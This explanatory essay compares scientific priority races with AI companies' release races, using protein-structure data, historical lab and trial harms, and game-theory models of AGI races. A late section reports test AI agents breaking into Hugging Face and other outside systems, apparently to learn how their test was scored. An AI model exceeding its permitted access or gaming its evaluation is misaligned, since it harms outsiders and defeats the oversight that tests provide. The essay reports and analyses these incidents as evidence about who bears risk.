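# How Races for Scientific Priority Differ from Commercial Races to Release Frontier AI Models

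## What is being compared when an AI release race is likened to a race for scientific priority?

A priority race is a contest between researchers to publish a result first and receive the credit for it. A release race is a contest between AI companies to release more capable models before their rivals do, and it starts again with each generation of models. Competitors in both races can save time by leaving out checks. For example, a biologist can publish without repeating an experiment, and an AI company can shorten the tests that look for dangerous behaviour in a new model. A shortcut is any way of saving time that raises the chance of error or harm, and risk acceptance is the decision to take a shortcut knowing that it raises that chance.

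Scientists have raced for priority for centuries, and scholars have written about these races since at least the 1950s. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time, have raced for only a few years. Scientific races have the longer record, so people may look to them as a guide to AI races. How good a guide they are depends on four possible differences: who bears the risk, whether the reward is credit or money, how much the runner-up loses, and how many compete.

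### Credit for the first to publish

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of priority in a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. Scientists cannot easily own or sell a basic discovery. Merton argued that they are left with other people's recognition that they made it. Under a convention called the priority rule, that recognition goes to whoever publishes first. Recognition has practical value because, as the economists Hill and Stein (2025) point out in *Race to the Bottom*, a scientist's reputation leads to grants, promotion and prizes.

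Scientists say a team has been scooped when another team working on the same result publishes it first. A scooped team that finishes a month later gets much less reward for the same work. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) cite an explanation from Partha Dasgupta and Paul David: the later team cannot prove that it would have reached the result without help from the published paper.

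Charles Darwin nearly lost priority for the theory of natural selection in 1858. He had worked on it for some twenty years without publishing it when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript that closely resembled his own unfinished book. Darwin was distraught. His evidence was as good as before, but he could no longer count on getting credit for the theory.

### What AI companies race for

Customers are the most obvious prize in a release race. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that an early release "captures market share and mindshare". Software developers build on the system that comes out first, users find it hard to switch, and the first company keeps a reputation for being first.

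Capital and staff are also at stake. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes frontier developers with multi-billion-dollar valuations and rising pay packages for leading researchers. A company that looks like the leader can presumably raise money and hire more easily.

The last prize is a lead in building the next model. Because AI models help with AI research, a company can benefit from a new model through internal deployment, which means using it in the company's own work, including building the next model, before or without releasing it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this feedback from one model to the next in a formal model of labs competing for commercial leadership.

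The two kinds of race differ in what the winner must disclose. A scientist has to publish the result to win, so the losers can read the paper and build on it, as Hill and Stein observe scooped teams doing. A company that releases a model sells the use of it and can keep the method to itself, along with whatever the model contributes to its successor.

The two kinds of race also differ in whether they end. The race to determine a protein's structure is over once one team publishes it, but a release race has no such point, because a company that trails in spring can lead by autumn. Much of the theoretical work on AI nonetheless assumes a race with a finish line. The working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, studies firms racing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of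 cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. OpenAI writes about the same race in its Charter, where it expresses concern about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A race to AGI, with one prize for one achievement, is more like a priority race than ordinary model releases are. Frontier developers may well be in both the AGI race and the release race, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

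### Who draws the comparison

Few people, if any, have argued at length that release races work like priority races. The closest published comparison is between priority races and patent races, which Hill and Stein call a common one. They agree that both contests reward people for producing knowledge that others can use, encourage disclosure, and speed up discovery. But inventors in a patent race compete for profits, while scientists compete for journal placement, citations and recognition from their peers. By that distinction, a release race is more like a patent race.

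The two literatures do share their mathematics. Hill and Stein's account of hurried science builds on the patent-race models that Glenn Loury published in 1979 and Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1980, and Gan cites the same two papers as precursors of his model of AI labs. Both kinds of race therefore have the same basic set-up, in which several parties compete, arriving early brings a reward, and hurrying has a drawback. The shared ancestry doesn't show how large the reward or the drawback is in either case.

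Some writers on AI have mixed the two kinds of reward without comparing them. Conn (2017), writing for the Future of Life Institute, expected that the first teams to develop AI technologies would gain "money, prestige, and market power". Katja Grace wrote of "researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune" in a 2023 essay for TIME against the picture of AI as an arms race. She inferred that the people in the race may want it to continue when society as a whole would not. Her inference requires only that what the racers stand to lose differs from what everyone else stands to lose, whatever the mix of fame and fortune.

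### Wrong results and injured people

In this comparison, "risk" can mean error risk, the chance that a result is wrong or poorly made, or harm risk, the chance that the work hurts someone. Switching between the two meanings causes much confusion.

Scholars of priority races have mostly studied the risk of error. Darwin complained that attaching the first describer's name to a species rewarded "hasty and careless work", and modern researchers have studied the same problem with better data. Hill and Stein judge protein structures by how well they fit the experimental measurements. They count the cost of haste mainly as the money later teams spend redoing the work, and they include no injuries to people.

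People fear release races because they could cause harm. Qi lists misuse, misinformation and lost jobs among the possible harms of a premature release, while Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are concerned about a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competition can lead to harm when one company announces a breakthrough and its rivals rush out their own releases, often cutting short the safety evaluations they had planned.

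Not every error causes harm. A wrong result about a drug can injure a patient, but a faulty model may only annoy its users. The more important question is whether the work that prevents errors also prevents harm. In Qi's model it does, because the same development time makes a system both better and safer, so a company that wants a good product also gets some safety. This closely resembles the scientist's choice in Hill and Stein between letting a project mature and publishing before somebody else does. Gan assumes instead that danger rises with capability and that only safety research reduces it. If that is nearer the truth, a company could keep improving its product without reducing the main danger.

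### When a racer takes a shortcut

To compare a scientist with a company, one needs a rule that fits both. A racer takes a shortcut when

g × t > s × p × L

Here t is the time saved and g is the racer's private gain per unit of time, so g × t is the gain from the shortcut. The added probability of harm is p, the size of the harm is L, and the share of it that the racer bears is s. For error risk, L is the loss the error causes. The rest of the expected harm, (1 − s) × p × L, is the externality, which falls on other people and which the racer leaves out of the calculation. A racer who cares about hurting strangers acts as though s were larger than any court or market would make it.

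In an invented example, a team can skip a two-week check. Each week gained is worth 3 units to the team, so skipping the check gains it 3 × 2 = 6 units. Skipping also adds 10 percentage points to the probability of a harm of 100 units, of which the team would bear 80 percent, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 units. The team does the check because the expected loss from skipping it is larger than the gain.

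Each of the four differences affects particular terms in this sum. The table starts from the same invented case and changes only those terms. The directions of change are also invented, and we would need evidence to establish whether real races differ in these ways.

| Difference | Terms | Invented change | Gain (g × t) | Cost borne (s × p × L) | Shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | none | none | 6 | 8 | No |
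| Who bears the risk | s and L | L rises to 1,000, s falls to 0.05 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Credit or money | g | g rises to 5 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Runner-up's loss | g | the runner-up loses less, so g falls to 2 | 4 | 8 | No |
| Number of competitors | g and s | g rises to 3.5, s falls to 0.6 | 7 | 6 | Yes |

In the row on who bears the risk, the harm is ten times as large as before, yet the racer is now willing to risk it because nearly all of it falls on others. In Qi's model, the firm bears none of the harm. Its profit depends on the release date, the quality of the AI model and the firm's market share, with no term for harm, which amounts to s = 0. Such a firm is held back only by the higher price it can charge for a better AI model.

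Part of the gain g is what finishing earlier would be worth without any rivals. The rest comes from the contest, and depends on the prize share (the part of the competitors' total reward that depends on who wins) and on contest sensitivity (how much a given head start raises a competitor's odds of winning the prize). Hill and Stein note that if credit were split evenly, nobody would have a reason to compete to publish first. The opposite extreme is a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to finish gets the whole reward. Theorists have often assumed that science works this way, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes AI development as increasingly similar to such a contest. Neither assumption should be accepted without measurement.

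More competitors can raise or lower g. With many rivals, a week's delay is more likely to let one of them in first, but each racer also has a smaller chance of winning whatever it does. The number of competitors also affects s when the harm would strike all of them, as a catastrophe would. In Gan's model, each lab bears only part of the hazard that its own speed adds. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out of the race suffers from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The rule reflects this in p, which includes only the probability of harm that the racer's own shortcut adds, so danger that rivals will create regardless gives the racer no reason to hold back.

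The rule is a simplification because it assumes that racers calculate dispassionately with a fixed g, while real racers may respond to their position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a two-player race where they chose between safe and unsafe development, and found the effect stated in its title. Racers can respond this way only if they know they are behind. James Watson knew whom he had to beat to the structure of DNA, and Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, notes Watson's "close awareness of the champion rival" in his memoir. By contrast, the scientists in Hill and Stein's model cannot see one another's progress until the race is over. AI companies announce their models publicly, so each company's position is much easier to judge, at least until internal deployment hides part of it.

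### What it means to understate or overstate the pressure

Suppose a shortcut would save an AI developer and a scientist the same amount of time and add the same probability of harm. If the developer would accept it and the scientist would refuse, the academic comparison understates the pressure on AI developers. In the reverse case, it overstates the pressure. Because t and p are the same for both, the rule requires comparing only g / (s × L), the private gain from a unit of time divided by the harm that the racer would personally bear. The racer with the higher figure will accept the riskier shortcut. In the starting case above, the team would skip its two-week check at any added probability of harm below 7.5 percent. If the harm were ten times larger and fell mostly on other people, the limit would rise to 12 percent.

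Large sums of money therefore don't by themselves determine whether a developer takes the shortcut. Suppose that a developer's g and L are both ten times the scientist's, and that it too would bear 80 percent of the harm. It would gain 60 from the shortcut and expect to bear 80 in harm, so it refuses, as the scientist does under the same pressure. But if a third party pushed both of them into the shortcut anyway, the expected harm to outsiders would be 2 from the scientist and 20 from the developer. A comparison that gets the pressure right can therefore still mislead about the damage.

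## What does racing for priority do to scientific work?

Scientists who expect competition work faster and do poorer work, at least in structural biology, the field with the best data. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, measures both effects using the field's records. A survey, a simulation and a laboratory game support the same conclusion, though each is weaker evidence.

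### When to stop working on a project

Hill and Stein begin with a theoretical model of a scientist deciding when to publish a project already under way. The longer she works, the better the result, though each extra month adds less than the month before. Even if she knows she has no competitors, she would rather have the reward this year than next, so she stops when the work's rate of improvement has fallen to the rate at which she discounts future rewards.

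Now suppose that another team may be working on the same problem, out of her sight. Each further month adds a risk that they publish first, so she stops sooner. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with the shortcut rule, she stops when

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + c(W − R) / (D × (2W − c(W − R)))

Here m is the time she spends and Q(m) is the quality she reaches, so the left side is the rate at which the work is still improving. Her discount rate is r, and c is the probability that a rival has started. The winner receives credit W, the runner-up receives R, and D is the longest gap she expects between the two teams' starting dates. The long expression on the right is the pressure from the race. It is zero if there is no rival or if both places earn the same credit, and it grows if rivals tend to start at about the same time. Contest sensitivity in this model is c / 2D. If there is a 50% chance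 that a rival has started and the teams start up to twelve months apart, a month's head start raises her chance of winning by about 2 percentage points.

A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a project reaches 1 − e^(−m) of its potential quality after m years of work, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. A scientist who knows she has no rival works for 2.4 years and reaches 91 percent of that potential. Now suppose the runner-up gets half the winner's credit and the teams start up to a year apart. She works for 1.6 years and reaches 80 percent if the chance of a rival is 50 percent, and works for 1.3 years and reaches 72 percent if the chance is 90 percent.

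The project's importance is not in the equation. Doubling the credit for both first and second place doubles what she gains by publishing early and what she loses by publishing poor work, so the two effects cancel. Importance affects her haste only by attracting rivals. Both scientists invest more in starting a project when it looks promising, so each is more likely to face a competitor. In the model, the most promising projects therefore attract the most competition and, as a result, the most rushed and lowest-quality work.

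In this model, the haste is wasteful because someone who cared only about the knowledge, not who found it, would choose the same publication date as a scientist working alone.

### Why proteins allow a test

Structural biologists can check this prediction because, unlike researchers in most fields, they can score how well a team carried out a project separately from how interesting its topic is. They deposit their finished structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from 1971, and most journals have required them to do so since the late 1990s.

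Most of these structures come from X-ray crystallography. A team grows crystals of the protein, which can take much trial and error, then fires X-rays at a crystal and builds an atomic model that fits the resulting pattern. More time spent on the crystals gives sharper data, and more time spent on the model gives a closer fit. Hill and Stein built a quality index from three measures: the sharpness of the data, the model's fit to data the team set aside while building it, and the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at implausible angles. The archive's own software calculates or checks all three, so researchers cannot make their results look better than they are.

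For most structures, the archive also records when the team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the structure. The time between these dates measures how long the team worked on the later stages. It excludes growing the crystals, often the slowest part, so Hill and Stein are more cautious about their results on speed than about those on quality.

The researchers started with 128,876 protein structures that scientists had deposited between 1971 and 2018. They kept only the first structure of each protein, because scientists race to be first, and only projects that produced a single structure. Some smaller exclusions left 20,434 structures. The main results concern the 16,215 of these that ordinary university and industry scientists had solved.

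The hardest thing to measure was potential, meaning how promising a protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. Hill and Stein predicted how often other researchers would cite each structure in its first three years, using only facts scientists could have known in advance, such as the organism the protein comes from, the gene that encodes it and the number of earlier papers about it. A statistical procedure picked the useful predictors from more than 4,000 candidates. The predictions account for only about 18 percent of the variation in actual citation rankings, but scientists choosing a project cannot foresee its citations perfectly either.

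### What happened to the promising proteins

The main comparisons are between a protein at the 90th percentile of potential and one at the 10th. The high-potential protein was 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a priority race, against a base rate of about 6 percent. Scientists finished it about two and a half months sooner, or 11 percent faster than the typical 1.8 years. Its quality score was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

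Hill and Stein compared promising and unpromising projects by the same lead scientist to rule out the possibility that careless scientists simply prefer fashionable proteins. Most of the quality gap remained, at roughly half a standard deviation. The speed gap shrank until they could no longer distinguish it from zero, so the finding about quality is firmer.

The archive shows a race when a losing team had already deposited its structure by the time the winner's became public. Teams in these races finished about five months faster than others, but their structures were not measurably worse. Hill and Stein attribute this to how crudely the archive measures competition. Scientists hurry because they fear a rival, who may never appear, and a team in a recorded race may not have known about the other one. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that the evidence on quality depends on using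 a protein's traits as a proxy for expected competition. One such trait is the protein's origin. Human proteins attract more races than others, presumably because of their medical uses, and judging by their size, they are no harder to solve. Hill and Stein estimate that the extra competition shortens the work by about two months and lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

### Scientists with less to gain from publishing

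The structures of promising proteins might be poorer because they are harder to determine, not because of racing. Adjusting for molecule size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the estimated quality gap by only about a tenth. But proteins may be difficult in ways that size does not capture.

Structural-genomics groups provide the best answer to this objection. These large, publicly funded teams aim to solve many different kinds of protein so that later structures are easier to find. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures in the sample, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If difficulty caused the poor quality of promising structures, it should have affected these groups just as much.

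Competition affected these groups much less. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, while other scientists spent less time on the promising ones. Quality declined with potential in both samples, but the decline was 0.4 standard deviations larger among the scientists who depended on publication. Quality was similar in the two samples for the least promising proteins, and the gap widened as potential rose, as one would expect if competition were responsible. By this comparison, competition shortened the work on promising proteins by more than four months.

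The structural-genomics groups finished more than a year sooner than other scientists on average, probably in part because they often wrote no paper. They also tended to choose smaller, less studied proteins. The comparison depends on how the behaviour of structural-genomics groups and of other scientists changes as proteins become more promising, and it assumes that hidden difficulty rises with potential equally for both. That assumption could be wrong, because nobody assigned scientists to the groups at random. It is still the strongest evidence available that the reward causes the rush, because both faced much the same scientific problems with different rewards.

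The structural-genomics groups still lose some quality on promising proteins, perhaps because they care about priority a little or because those proteins are somewhat harder to work on. If the groups do race a little, 0.4 standard deviations underestimates the damage from competition.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they controlled who expected competition. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and the rest read that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would submit in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer of six checks, such as repeating the key experiments and reviewing the code, with a score 3.4 percent lower. The drop was between 5 and 10 percent for repeating the main experiment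 and running additional ones.

The biologists planned to spend a third less time but to drop very few of the checks. Some of the saving may have come from longer hours or a narrower paper, and some from doing the same checks less thoroughly, but the answers don't show which. Only savings that make errors more likely count as shortcuts, so the fall in time alone would exaggerate how many shortcuts a race produces. The biologists were also describing what they intended to do, and only about one in ten of those who received the questionnaire completed it. A larger survey of more than 8,000 researchers, in fields from ecology to social psychology, found that expecting competition led researchers to plan less time for the work in every field and fewer checks in nearly all of them. Structural biologists linked promising projects with competition more strongly than researchers in any other field,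 so the most promising projects elsewhere are probably less rushed relative to the rest.

### What the haste costs

Quick, rough work does little damage if the next team can build on it. If an ornithologist hurriedly surveys the egg proteins of 350 bird species, a colleague can add another 350. But a better protein structure usually needs a new crystal, new X-ray data and a new model, so the second team has to repeat nearly all the work.

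Later teams eventually produced better structures, which closed about three quarters of the gap between the original quality and what Hill and Stein estimate the structural-genomics groups would have achieved. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. In the meantime, many structures were of little use for designing drugs, which requires an accurate model of the protein that the drug will bind to. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary scientists were less sharp than a common guideline for drug design recommends, and about 45 percent missed the guideline for fit.

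Hill and Stein estimate that improving structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They multiplied the number of repeat structures by a cost of $80,000 to $160,000 each. The number of repeats affects the estimate more than the cost of each one. The top of the range counts all 54,816 repeat structures, including many that improved nothing. Counting only repeats that raised quality gives a range of $1.5 billion to about $3.3 billion, and even some of those might have happened without a race, as equipment improved. The estimate leaves out losses from the delay, which would raise the total. It also leaves out the benefits of rivalry, such as greater effort, and Hill and Stein decline to say that science would be better with less competition.

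Structural biologists once had a custom that limited the problem. A team that grew crystals of a protein would announce it, and others usually left that team alone to finish the structure. Teams still competed to grow the crystals, which was useful because several teams have a better chance of succeeding than one, but the team that succeeded was not under pressure to rush the rest of the work. The custom died out as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

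### Small samples without a decision to cut corners

The scientists in this model choose how much to hurry. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) used a computer simulation to show that bad habits could also spread without anybody choosing them. The simulated scientists differ in how large a sample they collect before publishing. A larger sample makes a study more reliable but takes longer to collect, so a rival is more likely to publish first. In each generation, newcomers tend to copy the scientists who earned the most.

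In simulations where the first scientist to publish was rewarded more than the second, samples shrank over the generations and the average study became less informative. More intense competition made this worse. Scientists who happened to use small samples did well and others imitated them, so none had to calculate that a smaller sample was worth the risk. Knowingly accepting risk may therefore be only part of how competition changes a profession.

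Tiokhin and colleagues also tested reforms. Giving more credit for second results reduced the harm, which supports the policy of journals such as *eLife* that agree to consider findings another team has just published. More surprisingly, making studies take longer to set up also helped. Suppose a study takes 10 days to set up and one more day for each participant. A scientist can then run nearly four studies of 20 people in the time that one study of 100 people takes. If setting up takes 100 days, she can run fewer than two, so small samples save her much less time. Requiring scientists to register their plans in advance might therefore discourage small samples, while faster decisions by journals might encourage them.

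Another reform backfired in the simulation. Many scientists want journals to reward studies that find no effect, but larger rewards for these negative results led the simulated scientists to use smaller samples. A small study often misses a real effect, and its negative result earned as much as one from a large study.

A simulation of this kind can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. *The natural selection of bad science*, which presents an earlier model of the same type, describes the model's purpose as checking the logic of a hypothesis and sharpening its predictions so that others can more easily prove them wrong. Here the hypothesis is that rewards for priority are enough to shrink samples, provided that large samples take longer and that scientists copy success. The simulation does not show that real samples have shrunk for this reason, or by how much. Tiokhin recounts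 in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* that one reviewer found the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The criticism is fair for the effect of priority, which follows almost directly from the assumptions. It applies less to the result on negative findings, which the researchers had not expected, although that result also depends on assuming that a weak study earns as much as a strong one.

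Tiokhin and Maxime Derex had earlier tested the basic idea on people, in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. Participants gathered information before making a guess. Those who faced competition gathered less information and guessed less accurately, and there was no evidence that competition made them work faster. A game is very different from a career in research, but the results do show how real people responded to competition.

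### Poor work and dangerous work

All of this evidence is about error risk. Even the six checks in the survey were meant to ensure that a paper was sound, not to protect laboratory staff, patients or the public.

The difference between error risk and harm risk matters here because scientists bear part of the loss from their own poor work. In Hill and Stein's model, a rushed paper earns a scientist less credit, but she hurries because the danger of losing the race outweighs that loss. She might behave differently if skipping a step could let a dangerous virus escape the laboratory. She might refuse to skip it out of conscience or fear of punishment, or skip it because most of the harm would fall on strangers. The evidence on proteins and sample sizes can't show which she would do, so it doesn't support the claim that priority races make scientists accept danger to other people.

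## Who is harmed by a shortcut, and who answers for it?

Scientists in some other fields have put people in danger, and the records show who was hurt and how much the race for priority contributed. A shortcut can harm the racers themselves, or their staff, who chose the job but not the shortcut. It can also harm patients or users, who accept some risk but rely on the racer to tell them how much, and outsiders, who never agreed to any risk. In the shortcut rule, s is the share of the harm that the racer bears. It is close to 1 when racers endanger only themselves and close to 0 when they endanger only outsiders, unless someone holds them accountable.

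### Chemists who poisoned themselves

For most of the nineteenth century, chemists tried to isolate fluorine, the most reactive element. They worked with hydrofluoric acid, whose fumes attack the skin, eyes and lungs. Humphry Davy reported in *Some Experiments and Observations on the Substances Produced in Different Chemical Processes* (1813) that the fumes had made his fingers sore beneath the nails and hurt his eyes for hours.

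Henri Moissan, who isolated fluorine in 1886, listed the casualties of earlier attempts in an 1897 lecture. One of two brothers named Knox spent three years in Genoa after their experiments and came back still suffering. A chemist named Louyet took too few precautions and died. George Gore's *On Hydrofluoric Acid* records that Professor Nicklès of Nancy died in 1869 after accidentally inhaling the vapour while trying to isolate fluorine.

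These men bore most but not all of the harm themselves. Gore mentions that another chemist, Edmond Frémy, assisted at Louyet's experiments, so he was presumably near the same fumes. They also knew the danger, because Davy had urged all chemists in print to take the greatest precautions. Some of them still took fatal risks, even with s close to 1. Making racers bear the harm gives them a reason to be careful, but evidently doesn't guarantee that they will be.

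Priority explains only a little of this. Davy had rivals in Paris, Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Louis Jacques Thénard, who carried out one of his main experiments before he published his own account. But the search took more than seventy years, and Moissan says few people worked on the problem after 1856, discouraged by Frémy's long record of failures. He describes Louyet as "carried away by his researches", which sounds more like absorption in the work than fear of being scooped. Distillations' *Not-So-Great Moments in Chemical Safety* (2008) attributes the accidents to fluorine's reactivity and poor safety practices. The honour of being first probably drew some chemists to the problem, but there is little sign that it made them rush their experiments.

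### A patient who was not warned

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder when he joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial tested whether a modified virus could safely carry corrective genes to the liver. He died on 17 September 1999, four days after the infusion (Weiss and Nelson, *Penn Settles Gene Therapy Suit*, 2000). His father wrote in *Seeking justice for my son* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009) that nobody had told either of them that monkeys had died in an earlier trial.

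A volunteer can agree only to the risks he hears about. Gelsinger had accepted some risk for the sake of the research, but he could not judge how much because no one had told him about the monkeys. In this respect, an unwarned patient is in much the same position as an outsider.

The family sued, and The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000) reported their claim that two senior figures stood to profit from a successful trial because they owned gene-therapy patents. One was James Wilson, director of the university's gene-therapy institute. *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania*, by the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (2009), re-examines the case as one of money, prestige and conflicts of interest. It cites, among other evidence, a 1994 university letter setting out how many shares James Wilson would hold in a company called Genovo.

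Priority and money are hard to separate in this case, because the first team to make gene therapy work could have expected a good deal of both. Ambition may well have made the researchers more willing to proceed. But the public allegations concerned patents, shares and what the volunteers were told, not a race against a rival laboratory. The case is better evidence that a researcher's private interests can endanger a patient than that a priority race did so.

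The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then shut down the institute's human trials, according to CBS News' *Gene Therapy Death Lawsuit Settled*. The university settled with the family in November 2000 for an undisclosed sum. In 2005 it paid the federal government $517,496 to resolve allegations of false statements and claims, and a hospital that had helped with the trial paid $514,622, according to Relias Media's *Settlement reached in Gelsinger death*. Three researchers also accepted restrictions on their future work, according to American Medical News (2005). The settlement with the government included no admission of guilt.

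The researchers lost some freedom to work, while institutions paid the government. Insurers were among those who approved the family's settlement, so they probably paid part of it. A payment by an insurer or employer compensates the victim, but it deters the researcher only if the payer then changes how the researcher works.

### Bird flu and the public

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. Researchers use ferrets because the animals catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Nobody is known to have caught either laboratory virus, but if one that spread easily among humans had escaped, it could have infected people who had never heard of the experiments.

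Both teams wanted to publish, and each had reason to care about the other's progress, but most of the danger came from the choice of experiment. An unhurried team with no rival would have made the same kind of virus. Competition would have added to the danger if a team had relaxed its containment to save time, but the public debate was about whether anyone should do such work and publish the methods, not about whether these teams had rushed. Priority probably mattered more to the question of publication, because a scientist who cannot publish the full result loses some of the credit.

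In December 2011 a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the two papers leave out key details. In January 2012 about forty flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. During that year the panel changed its advice, and both papers appeared in full.

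Competing scientists can evidently agree to stop, but the two leaders gave up unusually little in this case. They had already finished the disputed experiments, and they published them while the pause was still in force. They lost time only on the next round of work, which everyone else had also stopped. Agreeing to pause would have been much harder for a team a month from finishing, with a rival still at work.

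### AI agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

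At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, dating back to April, that it had configured wrongly. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In June, a developer's test agents also reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

These victims were outsiders to the tests, not customers who had accepted a risk in return for using a model. The first burden fell on them, because they had to find out what the agents had reached and secure their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also lost time, because both paused some of their work. Any cost to the victims that the developers do not reimburse is an externality.

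The incidents are weak evidence that a release race caused the harm. They happened during tests of the models, so they are not examples of a company skipping tests to release sooner. Haste may have contributed to the agents' poor isolation, but so may inexperience with a new kind of test. The incidents are much better evidence of who gets hurt when a developer makes a mistake. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the unintended results of AI autonomy.

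Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains why it matters whether the victims are customers. Customers who know a product is dangerous pay less for it or go elsewhere, so the company has a commercial reason to protect them. Outsiders have no such influence. One of Trout's examples of an accident that harms outsiders is a model that copies itself to other servers while still in testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The incidents of 2026 were accidents of the same type, though they did not go that far.

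### Would fear for itself make a developer careful?

A developer might be careful even if outsiders could not make it pay, because a large enough catastrophe would strike its own staff and owners as well. David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear would not hold a racer back. His argument rests on five premises:

1. Two players are racing to deploy AGI.
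2. The first to deploy it pays a cost I and, if all goes well, takes nearly the whole prize, V.
3. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises the longer the players spend on safety research.
4. An unsafe AGI ruins both players, at a cost of D to each, whichever of them deployed it.
5. If one player holds back, the other deploys, with the same chance of ruin.

The player that deploys first can expect a payoff of

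πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the player that holds back can expect

−(1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels when a player compares them, leaving πV − I. Deploying first is better whenever V is larger than I / π, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Deploying it lowers a player's payoff by 10, and the first player to deploy wins a prize worth 30 if the AGI is safe. If it is unsafe, every player loses 200. A player that goes first expects 24 − 40 − 10 = −26, while a player that holds back as another deploys expects −40. A rational player therefore deploys the AGI, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed one.

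In this example, a player prefers to go first if the prize exceeds 12.5, but expects to gain from doing so only if it exceeds 62.5. Between these values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", players race against their own interest. A worse catastrophe widens this range. If the loss from ruin doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 while the lower limit stays at 12.5.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive as long as the other side refrains too. Because waiting avoids the ruin, a first strike becomes less attractive as the weapons become more destructive. In the AGI race as Tan describes it, waiting does not avoid the ruin. Dziuda makes much the same argument in words about firms that stay out of the race.

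### When a developer's own speed adds to the danger

The fifth premise, that ruin is just as likely if the other player deploys instead, is the weakest. It implies that a player cannot make the world safer by waiting. Tan's third premise suggests otherwise. If safety research takes time, a rival that deploys some months later will have done more of it, and its AGI will be somewhat less likely to cause ruin.

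Let a be the extra probability of ruin that comes from a player's own haste. If it waits, the chance of ruin falls from 1 − π to 1 − π − a. The two ruin terms no longer cancel completely, and deploying first is better only when

V > (I + aD) / π

The size of the catastrophe now affects the player's decision. If haste adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the player deploys first only when the prize exceeds 25, so it still does so for a prize of 30. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 400, the threshold rises to 37.5 and the player waits.

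Tan also considers a player that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Then a is negative, and fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to hurry. He finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The table applies each belief to the same invented numbers and adds two standards for comparison.

| Belief or standard | Lowest prize if ruin costs 200 | Lowest prize if ruin costs 400 |
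|---|---|---|
| The rival would cause the same risk | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The player's own haste adds 5 points of risk | 25 | 37.5 |
| The player's AGI is 5 points safer than the rival's | 0 | Below 0 |
| Deployment pays for the player, ruin included | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| Deployment pays for both players together | 112.5 | 212.5 |

The objection shrinks the suicide region but does not eliminate it. A player that admits its haste adds 5 points of risk still deploys for prizes far below 62.5, because it attributes the other 15 points to a race that would continue without it. It would wait for a prize of 62.5 only if it believed that its own deployment caused all the danger.

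How much of the danger a developer can fairly blame on others depends on its rivals. If the nearest one is a week behind, waiting adds almost no safety and Tan's conclusion nearly holds, but waiting adds a good deal if the nearest is two years behind. A fast developer may also make its rivals hurry, in which case a is larger than the risk from its own model alone. Gan's model of AI labs, which includes a shared hazard, allows for this kind of responsibility.

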